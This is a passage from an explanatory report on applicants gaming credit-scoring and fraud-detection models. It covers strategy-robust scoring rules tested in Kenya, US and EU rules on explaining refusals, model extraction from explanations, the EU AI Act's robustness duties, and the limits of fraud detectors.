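The pattern makes sense because texts are cheaper than calls, and calling people is easier than getting them to call back. Rewarding missed incoming calls also led participants to send more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring them. Some estimates are imprecise. For example, a direct comparison found that participants sent 24.5 more texts for each cent of reward, but the standard error was 16, so this response could be due to chance. The evidence that people responded is strong when all the rewarded behaviours are considered together.

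People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average than the rest.

Instead of running such an experiment, a lender could ask people what they expect. The researchers asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on them still predicted income much better than the standard rule did, though not intelligence.

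### Putting less weight on cheap behaviour

If everyone could change a feature equally easily, the researchers could subtract the same amount from every payment and lose no accuracy. The errors come from differences between people, as in the cut-off example. Suppose the correct payment equals a person's true value of a feature, x, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the people can't change the feature, and for the other half c is 0.5, so they raise it by 2β and collect an extra 2β². If the rule deducts the average gain, β², from every payment, it still overpays half the people by β² and underpays the others by β². A weight below 1 also pays too little for real differences in x. The average squared error is therefore:

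(1 − β)² + β⁴

A weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody reacted, but here it gives an error of 1. The best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29.

Björkegren and colleagues did the same calculation with many features and the costs they had measured. They call the result a strategy-robust rule. Their standard rule used LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum and drops the less useful features. Both rules could use at most three features, so that participants could understand them. The two rules for predicting income were as follows, in cents:

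| Item | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 301 | 305 |
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0 | −0.121 |

Under the standard rule, the formula predicts that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make 1.3 more calls. The robust rule puts almost three-quarters less weight on texts sent but nearly the same weight on calls, which are harder to alter.

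As with the online payments, leaving out every easily changed feature would discard useful information. The phone's average battery level, for instance, was among the best predictors and the easiest to change. The robust method can even put more weight on a changeable feature if the people who can change it most easily are the ones the rule should reward.

Lenders can also retrain a model after people have reacted to it, but then people react to the new model. In one simulation, where the researchers chose conditions that would make gaming very damaging, the standard rule's squared error rose from 0.25 on the original data to 4,198 after people responded. The first retraining reduced it to 1,491, but the second raised it to 4,215, and after a thousand rounds it was still alternating between high and low values. The robust rule's error was 6.9. Retraining looked much better in simulations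 based on the Kenyan data, where it came close to the robust rule after about four rounds before getting worse.

### Results with and without disclosure

For the complex challenges, the researchers randomly assigned participants to the standard or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. If the rule was disclosed, participants got its formula in plain language and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The challenges covered income, intelligence test scores, marital status, technical skills and several measures of phone use and social contacts.

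The table shows the root mean squared error over all the challenges. This is a typical gap, in dollars, between what the rule paid and what it should have paid given the person's actual characteristics.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly worse than the standard rule when people had no reason to react. When participants knew the rule, the robust rule's error was 11% lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). Its advantage when the rule was kept secret was small and could have been due to chance.

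Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%, while replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one increased error by only 9.3%. Disclosing the robust rule increased its error by about 11%. In the 2020 version, the first two figures were 23% and about 8%. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), an intermediate version whose main analysis covered only income and intelligence, they were 17% and 6%. The robust rule did better in every version, but the size of its advantage depends on which challenges the researchers include.

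The improvement was modest, about 51 cents on a payment of up to $10. For income alone, the error under disclosure fell from $3.68 to $3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, so neither rule could predict income well.

The average advantage may also be higher than it would be in a typical use. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in an online appendix that they chose characteristics partly because the two rules for predicting them differed enough. This criterion, which was not in their original plan, favours cases where gaming matters. On the other hand, they later found errors in how they had calculated the robust rules. They estimate that the median rule they used achieved 90% of the improvement expected from a corrected one.

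Their model also overestimated the damage participants would do to the disclosed standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule, $4.02, was close to the actual $4.13. But participants faced each challenge for only a week. Borrowers who use the same app for months can experiment and exchange tips, and a fraudster who doesn't intend to repay has more to gain.

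### People who change the wrong thing

The best-response formula assumes that people know the rule and can work out what to do about it. When the rule was secret, participants in Kenya often couldn't work out what to do. In the income challenge, they appeared to make fewer calls and send more texts, although the standard rule rewarded the opposite. These differences could be chance, but across all the challenges, only 38.5% of the estimated changes under secrecy were in the direction the rule rewarded.

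Disclosure raised the share of estimated changes that were in the right direction to 75%. In focus groups, people had struggled with decimals, so the researchers used whole numbers, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls. Participants seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, whereas the formula predicts equal responses.

Researchers have begun to study such mistakes directly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who misunderstand either the rule or how one feature affects another. It also cites Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, who combined theory with user studies and described behavioural responses as a "double-edged sword".

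An applicant's mistake can help or hurt a lender. If an unqualified applicant works on a feature that the model hardly uses, the lender still correctly refuses them. But suppose a lender has raised its cut-off from 50 to 60 because it expects everyone to add points. A qualified applicant with a true score of 55 who thinks 58 will be enough adds only three points and is refused. The lender loses a good customer because it assumed that applicants would respond perfectly.

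### Gaming or improvement

Björkegren and colleagues treated every response as manipulation. This was reasonable in their experiment, since making more calls for a week doesn't raise anyone's income. It is less reasonable for some behaviour that real lenders reward, such as saving. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed the chance of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving money in mobile accounts. Someone who saves to impress a lender also has more money to repay the loan. A rule that gives savings little weight because people can change them would discourage saving, even though saving may reduce defaults.

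Other researchers therefore ask whether a response changes the outcome that the institution cares about. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) studied when a rule can encourage one kind of effort over another. They found that a rule can't do this if people could improve their features by moving their effort to an activity that the institution doesn't want.

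An applicant can clear a card balance with a relative's loan just before applying. This improves the score as much as repaying from savings and takes less effort, however much weight the lender gives the balance. Using balances from a whole year would help the lender reward real repayment.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved that any method for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a problem of cause and effect. For example, borrowers with savings might default less because the money helps them through a bad month, or because careful people tend both to save and to repay. If savings prevent default, rewarding them makes borrowers safer. If carefulness explains the difference, a careless borrower who saves only to qualify is as risky as before. A lender's past loans may show the same correlation in both cases.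 To learn which explanation is right, the lender could reward a random group of borrowers for saving and compare their later defaults with those of other borrowers.

Both views treat false statements as gaming, but they differ about real changes in behaviour. A lender that guards against every response may discourage good changes. However, a lender that uses only features known to cause repayment may predict defaults less accurately, because it has to ignore features that predict repayment without causing it.

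### The cost to honest applicants

Even a rule that correctly identifies gaming can burden people who deserve approval. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measured this "social burden" as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. They showed that an institution increases this burden when it makes its rule stricter to keep it accurate.

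In the cut-off example, if everyone can and will add up to 10 points, raising the cut-off from 50 to 60 means the lender accepts all the qualified applicants and no one else. But qualified applicants with true scores from 50 to 59 have to add an average of 5.5 points to be accepted, while unqualified applicants add none because they can no longer reach the cut-off.

The burden is also uneven when some people can change their features more easily than others. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan studied this problem in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a partial remedy, a training method that lets the institution give up some accuracy for better outcomes for the people it judges.

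Reducing a feature's weight has a different effect from raising a cut-off. In the invented payment example, the standard rule paid people who couldn't change the feature 1 less than it should have. The robust rule reduced that shortfall to 0.35, but it also paid people with high true values less for those values. The main results from Kenya measure the accuracy of payments, so they don't show which participants gained or lost from the robust rule.

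*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as another way to discourage lying, one that doesn't ask more of honest applicants. Suppose the lender keeps its cut-off at 50 but checks one in five approved applications, and anyone caught exaggerating loses 50. The expected penalty of 10, plus the cost of adding even one point, exceeds the value of approval, so no unqualified applicant gains by exaggerating. An honest applicant with a score of 55 gets the loan without adding anything.

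## What the law makes lenders reveal and defend

In the Kenyan experiment, payments became less accurate when people knew the rule, which gives a lender a reason to tell applicants as little as possible. But people refused credit need to know why to correct a mistake in their records or become a better risk. Lenders in the United States and the European Union must give them some explanation. From December 2027, the EU will also require some scoring models to resist manipulated inputs.

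### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must normally notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

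The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that when a lender uses a scoring model, the reasons it gives must be factors that the model actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with repayment is unclear, as it might be with "age of automobile". But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

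One accepted way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Suppose that people who barely pass the invented scorecard earn an average of 2.6 a month and owe 18. Income adds 2.34 to their score and debt subtracts 1.44. For the refused applicant, who earns 2.4 and owes 30, income adds 2.16 and debt subtracts 2.40. The applicant is 0.18 behind on income and 0.96 behind on debt, so the lender would list "liabilities" as the first reason.

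When a refusal relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used that the Act covers. The lender must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. Insurers must also send FCRA notices when they make an unfavourable decision because of a credit report, according to the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023).

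That circular warned lenders that ticking a reason on the regulator's sample form was enough only if the reason was specific and a principal cause of the refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had earlier rejected the excuse that an algorithm was too complex to explain. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents. In that Federal Register notice, the bureau said it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It complained that some of the documents went beyond the law, but did not single out either circular. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", though there is no sign that it has reinstated them.

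The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it survived the withdrawal. The CFPB amended Regulation B in July 2026, but *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, and none concerns these notices. A lender that can't work out why its model refused someone still can't write an accurate notice. It may be less likely to face federal action over this, because the CFPB has announced that it is reducing enforcement.

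### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading judgment on what a company must tell them.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but CK had to go back to court to get the ruling enforced. An expert appointed by the second court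 thought she should receive the formula and the value assigned to each of her factors. The expert also wanted her to have a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain, concisely and understandably, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Handing over a complex formula would not meet this duty, because it would not be intelligible. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation is called a counterfactual, for example "we would have approved your loan if your debts had been €3,000 lower".

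Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. The judges decided that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges found that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion.

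The judgment does not discuss gaming. A lender could argue that a detail is a trade secret partly because applicants would exploit it, but an authority or court would decide whether to withhold it.

### What an explanation gives away

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a model from its answers. Lowd and Meek's 2005 work on spam filters was an early form of it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that customers of online prediction services could closely copy some models from the answers they received. For the simplest models, they only had to solve a set of equations.

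The invented scorecard is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose an attacker knows that it adds a fixed number to a weighted income and a weighted debt, but doesn't know the fixed number or the two weights. The attacker gets the exact probability for three records and converts each probability p back into a score with z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Monthly income | Liabilities | Probability disclosed | Score z |
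|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 3 | 30 | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 20 | 66.8% | 0.70 |

The first two records differ only by 1 in income, so the weight on income is 0.80 − (−0.10) = 0.9. The first and third differ only by 10 in debt, which changes the score by 0.80, so the weight on debt is −0.08. The fixed number is then −0.10 − (2 × 0.9) + (30 × 0.08) = 0.5. A linear score with n features has n + 1 unknown numbers, and n + 1 suitably different records are enough to find them all. Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages barely helps the lender. With 48%, 69% and 67%, the attacker would get weights of 0.88 for income and −0.079 for debt, and a fixed number of 0.52.

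A yes or no gives at most one bit of information, so it can at best halve the remaining possibilities. No number of yes-or-no answers can reveal the actual weights, because doubling every number in the formula and the cut-off would leave every decision the same. The attacker can still find the boundary between approval and refusal, which is all that evasion requires. Ten well-chosen queries can locate one point on the boundary to within a thousandth of the range searched. Twenty suitable points determine the boundary of a linear score with 20 features, so the attacker would need about 200 yes-or-no answers, compared with 21 if each answer were an exact score.

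A counterfactual gives the attacker a boundary point immediately. The table shows what various disclosures to the refused applicant would reveal.

| What the lender discloses | What it reveals about the scorecard |
|---|---|
| "Refused" | The score was below the cut-off |
| "Refused because of liabilities" | Debt counts, and was a principal reason |
| "Approved if your debts were 14,100 lower" | One point on the boundary |
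| "Your probability of repayment is 56%" | One equation with three unknown numbers |
| The formula | Every weight |

If the lender added that a monthly income 1,250 higher would also have been enough, the applicant would have a second boundary point. With two features, two points determine the entire boundary, so anyone who saw the letter could work out how much debt the lender would accept at any income. A US notice that just lists "liabilities" reveals much less, and most applicants could have guessed that debt counted against them.

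For more complicated models, a counterfactual reveals little about the decision boundary elsewhere. Researchers have since studied how to combine many counterfactuals to extract a model. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) describes surrogate models that copied the target better because their training used the fact that counterfactuals lie close to its boundary.

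Extraction is harder against a lender than against an online service, since each new explanation normally requires another application. But applicants could pool their letters. In the EU they might also be able to pool exact scores, because the Court of Justice indicated that CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile itself.

The danger of an explanation also depends on which features it mentions. Telling an applicant that a missed payment caused the refusal doesn't help them lie if the lender gets repayment histories from a credit bureau. A US lender can't mention only features it gets from third parties, because it has to disclose every principal reason. But it can verify any self-reported figure it expects to give as a reason.

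### Does secrecy help?

The case for secrecy is that attackers must spend time and submit applications to learn what disclosure would reveal. When the Kenyan researchers kept a rule secret, many people changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Secrecy could be particularly useful against people who would lie once but wouldn't organise dozens of trial applications.

Determined attackers can often learn enough to evade a system even when its workings are secret. The European bank's loan officers found entries that passed without knowing the formula, and one Kenyan fraudster reportedly used 30 SIM cards to study a lender. An honest applicant who applies once can't experiment like this. Without an explanation, someone like CK can't tell whether a company has used wrong data about her, or which part of her finances she would have to improve. Secrecy therefore harms her more than it harms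 an organised fraudster, even if it makes fraud somewhat harder.

Hiding a rule could even make a lender's own decisions worse, according to Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* In their model, applicants arrive one at a time, and each can change their record to any of a limited set of others. The lender sees the submitted record, later learns the correct decision, and can then adjust its rule. Applicants know either the current rule or only the earlier ones. If they know only the earlier ones, they respond to a weighted average that gives older rules less weight.

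Suppose the earlier lender, whose applicants can add up to 10 points to their scores, raises its cut-off from 50 to 60. If it discloses the change, an applicant with a true score of 45 can't reach 60 and has no reason to lie, so the lender sees the true 45. If the applicant knows only the old cut-off, they raise their score to 50. The lender still refuses them, but a submitted 50 could now represent any true score from 40 to 50. When the lender adjusts its rule, it has much less information about the people it refused.

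Shao and colleagues prove that this can greatly increase the number of mistakes. In some cases the number grows roughly in proportion to k, the largest number of true records that applicants could turn into the same submitted record. Here k is at least 11, one for each whole score from 40 to 50. In other cases it grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where each past rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. If γ is 0.9, 1/(1 − γ) is 10.

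These are worst-case results, and they depend on assumptions that don't fit lending well. Applicants know every past rule, so "hiding" a rule only means disclosing it late. The model doesn't cover lenders that never publish their rules. It also assumes that the lender finds out whether its refusals were correct, but a real lender rarely learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. Finally, the proof assumes that some available rule would make no mistakes once people had responded to it. A lender that used this rule from the start would make no mistakes whether or not the rule was secret, so secrecy does harm only while the lender is still learning.

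The theorem therefore shows that secrecy can backfire, but not that it usually does. In Kenya, both rules worked better when they were kept secret. The stronger argument for explanations is that honest applicants need them, and a lender can provide them without publishing its formula.

### The EU's duty to resist manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the high-risk rules will not normally cover the payment fraud detectors described earlier, even if they are easy to manipulate. The same is true of the motor insurance quotes, since the insurance category is limited to life and health.

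The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be able to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their weaknesses to change their output. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article defines as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

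Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much and override its output. Lenders and insurers that use such a system must assign this work to staff with suitable training and authority. The Act doesn't specify whether a person reviewing a loan application must see evidence beyond the submitted record.

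None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and life and health insurance, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system in lawful use before the rules apply is exempt until its developer significantly changes its design. The explanation of this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a lender would lose it by fitting the same type of model to new loans.

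The wording also leaves doubt about which attacks count. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret "robustness" as protection against unintentional problems and "cybersecurity" as protection against deliberate attacks. The European bank's loan officers would be hard to place in either category because they acted deliberately but were authorised users, not third parties. An applicant who understates their debts may not fit the definition of an adversarial example, because the model can give the right answer for the false record.

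Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, or explain what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness. It also regulates whole systems, while most technical researchers test models. This difference could help a lender whose scoring model is easily fooled by false incomes, because the system as a whole might be adequately protected if the lender verifies every income before using it.

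The purpose of the rules could affect what level of protection is "appropriate". Recital 66 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) justifies the high-risk requirements as reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A successful evasion attack on a credit model mainly costs the lender money. Honest applicants may suffer later if the lender responds by raising its cut-off or its interest rates, but the Act doesn't specify how much weight to give that harm.

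Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into tests. The European Commission asked for standards on robustness and cybersecurity by April 2025, but their delay was one reason for postponing the rules. A developer that follows an approved standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so the choice of tests will matter a great deal. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend testing credit models against several kinds of attack. The standards will also need to specify how to treat impossible records, since that choice largely determined how secure the Lending Club model looked in tests by Zeng and colleagues.

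## What detection can and cannot do

From December 2027, the EU will require high-risk credit models to include measures, where appropriate, to detect inputs designed to mislead them. Lenders and insurers have five main ways to detect such inputs: testing a record for contradictions, looking for unusual records, watching for repeated submissions, asking a person to review the case, and checking the facts with someone other than the applicant. Most of these methods examine only what the applicant supplied, so they often miss a false record that looks like an honest one.

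### Contradictions

A consistency rule checks that related parts of a record, such as a loan's amount and its instalment, agree. These rules take very little computing power to run. A broken rule is strong evidence that something is wrong, though the cause may only be a typing mistake.

Martin reports advice from Christa Malkin of the Australian broker group AFG, who says that the details in altered documents are usually inconsistent. The running balance on a bank statement may not add up, or the salary payments may not match the payslips. Suppose a statement opens at 1,000, shows wages of 1,708 and spending of 900, and closes at 1,208. It should close at 1,808, and the gap of 600 suggests that the wages were really 1,108.

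Martin (2026), in *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered*, reports warning signs from Australia's two main broker associations. The signs include file data that don't match the claimed source, and statements that look unusually clean or lack expected transactions. Because none of these signs proves fraud, the associations advise brokers to pause the application and seek independent verification.

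Consistency rules can't catch feasible records, which by definition obey the rules. In the FraudBench tests on Lending Club data, the rules stopped almost all attacks that weren't designed to obey them, but none that were.

### The same form and different facts

The invented lender approves an applicant who reports an income of 2.4 and debts of 15. Suppose it receives 100 applications with these figures. Ninety are truthful, and the other ten come from people who owe 30. If the lender approves them all, it should expect about 21 defaults instead of the 19 its model predicts. If it refuses them all, it turns away 90 honest applicants to stop ten dishonest ones. No rule that uses only these two figures can tell the truthful applications from the false ones, because the figures are the same on all 100.

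An extra feature helps only if honest and dishonest applicants differ on it. Suppose the lender can also see who makes large interest payments, and that 20% of honest applicants and 60% of dishonest ones do. Among the 100 applications, that is 18 honest people and six dishonest ones. So 25% of this group is lying, compared with 10% of all applicants. That may justify a phone call, although most of the group has told the truth.

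A lender may be able to tell that manipulation is happening without knowing who is responsible. If it normally receives about 500 applications at each score but receives 600 just above the cut-off, it can reasonably suspect that around 100 of those have been altered, but it can't tell from the count which ones.

### Unusual records and rare events

An anomaly detector measures how far a record departs from those the institution usually sees. It might flag an income far too high for the stated job, or a customer's first transfer abroad at three in the morning. It needs no examples of earlier attacks, so it can catch a new one if the resulting record looks unusual. But it can also flag the many honest people whose finances are unusual, and miss attackers, who have good reason to look ordinary. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods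 while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions.

The rarer fraud is, the less reliable any detector's alarms are. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large retail bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. The table applies that rate to 100,000 invented applications, so 1,000 are manipulated. The detector at first catches 80% of the manipulated applications and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. After attackers adapt, it catches only 30% of the manipulated applications.

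| | Before attackers adapt | After attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated applications flagged | 800 | 300 |
| Honest applications flagged | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| All applications flagged | 2,780 | 2,280 |
| Share of flagged applications that are manipulated | 29% | 13% |
| Manipulated applications missed | 200 | 700 |

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applicants are attackers, and a detector flags 80% of them and 2% of the honest applicants. It would raise 800 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, so most alarms would be false even before attackers adapt. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 0.8% of honest applicants.

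Overall accuracy barely reflects how much worse the detector performs after attackers adapt. The number of manipulated applications it misses rises from 200 to 700, but its accuracy falls only from 97.8% to 97.3%. A detector that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99%.

Some banks accept more false alarms than in this example. *FairGBM* (2022), which uses account-opening data from a large European bank, reports that at most 5% of honest customers may be wrongly blocked. At that rate, the detector would flag 4,950 honest applicants. Even if it caught 80% of the manipulated applications, only 14% of its alarms would be real.

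Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. In the account-opening data described in *Turning the Tables* (2022), a flag leads to a refusal, so a false alarm denies an honest person a bank account. A fraudster who succeeds quickly uses up the account's credit line or receives illicit payments through it. In the table, the detector initially flags about 2.5 honest applicants for every manipulated application, so it is worth using if missing a manipulated application does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. After attackers adapt, the ratio rises to 6.6. If a lender responds to an alarm by asking for more evidence, each false alarm does less harm, and the lender can tolerate more of them.

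### Repeated and linked submissions

A lender can also examine the queries that led up to a record. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes systems that store recent queries and flag a new one that is too similar to an earlier one. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look instead for patterns in the changes between successive queries, to detect an attack while the attacker is still preparing it.

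A lender has to decide how similar two applications must be before it flags them. If it flags loose matches, it will catch honest customers who correct a mistake or ask for a smaller loan. It may also mistake different people for the same applicant, because a loan form has far fewer fields than a photograph has pixels, and many applicants have similar jobs, incomes and debts. Requiring a closer match reduces these false alarms but makes attacks easier to miss.

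The strongest evidence from lending is Berg and colleagues' finding that extra scoring trials predict default. But when the European bank's cut-off was 14, about 88% of the loans that only just passed after more than two trials did not default within a year. Refusing all of them would have turned away about seven good borrowers for each defaulter. Repeated trials were therefore a good reason to review the file again rather than refuse the loan automatically.

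Monitoring misses anyone who lies once and gets the loan. It also misses an attacker who tests on a surrogate model, as Sony's researchers did before submitting altered transactions to the live system.

Organised groups leave more evidence because they need many accounts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) proposes combining weak signals from linked accounts, such as the use of a promotion or signs that a device is hiding its identity. Suppose one honest account in 50 shows such a signal. If accounts were independent, the chance of three honest accounts all showing it would be one in 125,000. But linked accounts often aren't independent, since a family may share a phone and an address. A lender therefore has to compare the group with other households or workplaces rather than with unrelated accounts.

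According to the paper, a group can't easily avoid this kind of detection even if it knows the method, because it would have to operate on a smaller scale or pay more to collect the money. The paper's tests involved abuse of online platforms, not loans. The Australian mortgage guidance similarly lists supporting information repeated across several applications as a warning sign. This kind of detection doesn't help with a single applicant who hides a debt, because there are no links to other applications to find.

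### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To know whether a detector works, a lender has to learn which applications were false. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls the wait for this information a "blind period". For card payments it may last days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make. A loan default usually takes months to appear.

A lender that refuses everyone its detector flags can't observe whether any of them would have repaid. Suppose the applicants behind the 200 manipulated applications it missed each owe 30 but stated 15. About 87 of them will default, and the lender may record their loans as ordinary bad loans. The other 113 will repay and look like honest customers.

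*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes delays that only make a lender's estimate of model performance out of date from delays that bias it. The estimate is otherwise sound if the outcomes that arrive are a fair sample, but it is biased if the model's own decisions determine which outcomes the lender sees. Waiting longer won't correct that bias.

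The bias can be large. Suppose the lender investigates every flagged application and so confirms all the manipulated ones, but eventually discovers only a tenth of the manipulated applications it failed to flag.

| | Before attackers adapt | After attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated applications caught | 800 | 300 |
| Missed applications discovered later | 20 | 70 |
| Detection rate the lender calculates | 98% | 81% |
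| True detection rate | 80% | 30% |

The lender would believe that it still catches four in five manipulated applications when it catches fewer than one in three. It would also record the 630 it never discovers as honest. If it trained its next detector on those records, the detector would learn to accept more applications like them.

*Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) measured delays in discovering corporate fraud. Regulators announced only 30% of the cases in the same year as the fraud, and some took more than a decade. The paper treated a company as reliably honest only after eight years without an accusation, because 2.2% of known cases took longer than that to discover. These figures include only frauds that regulators eventually found, so the true delays may be worse. A lender that relies on discovered cases has the same difficulty, although loan applications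 differ from corporate fraud.

Random audits can reduce the bias. Suppose the lender thoroughly checks 1,000 applications chosen at random from those its detector passed. It should find about two manipulated ones before attackers adapt and about seven afterwards. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, so the lender would need to repeat or enlarge the audit. But the increase would be a warning that the lender might not get from its ordinary records. To learn about refused applicants, the lender could approve a small random group and see who repays, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

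### Why detection isn't much easier than classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered record and classifying it correctly are closely related tasks, even though detection sounds easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

In his theorem, a detector either classifies a record or flags it. The detector resists changes up to a distance ε if it classifies the original record correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the same answer or flags it. Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that gives the correct answer for every alteration within ε/2, without flagging anything.

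Suppose an applicant on the invented scorecard earns 2.4 and owes 30, and a detector resists changes of up to 10 in this applicant's stated debt. The lender should refuse the applicant, who claims to owe only 25. The detector flags that figure.

1. The new classifier searches every figure within 5 of the stated one, from 20 to 30, for one that the detector doesn't flag.
2. There must be at least one, because the detector has to classify the true figure, 30, without a flag.
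3. Every figure from 20 to 30 is within 10 of the truth, so any answer the detector gives there must be the correct one, "refuse".
4. The classifier therefore refuses the applicant, although it never learns that the true figure is 30.

The proof also works in reverse, so a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that resists changes up to ε.

The theorem concerns the worst possible alteration within the distance, not a typical attack. The search may take impractically long when a record has many features, so the theorem doesn't give lenders a usable classifier. The distance must also be a true metric, so it must be the same in both directions, and a detour must never be shorter than the direct route. A distance that measures the difficulty of lying often fails this test, since an applicant may need a forged payslip to raise a stated income but nothing to lower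 it.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors for adversarial images. Twelve of the claims, if true, implied that classifiers could be far more resistant to attack than any then known. One team claimed that its detector withstood changes of size 2.9 on 75% of images. By the theorem, a slow classifier could then withstand changes of size 1.45 on the same share of images. The best existing classifier managed only 30%. Either the team had unknowingly made a breakthrough, or its tests were too weak. Detectors have often failed against attackers who know of them.

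Some false loan records are identical to honest ones, so a detector can't tell them apart. Suppose one applicant owes 20 but states 15, and another really owes 15, and their records are otherwise the same. A detector that refuses or flags the false record must do the same to the honest one, however much computing power or adversarial training it gets. The lender needs evidence from outside the record, which it may get from a person who examines the case or from a source the applicant doesn't control.

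### Risk managers who argued against the loan

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) provides some of the best evidence that human review helps. Tobias Berg, who also co-wrote the study of rescored loans, analysed 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves but needed a risk manager's agreement for the riskier ones.

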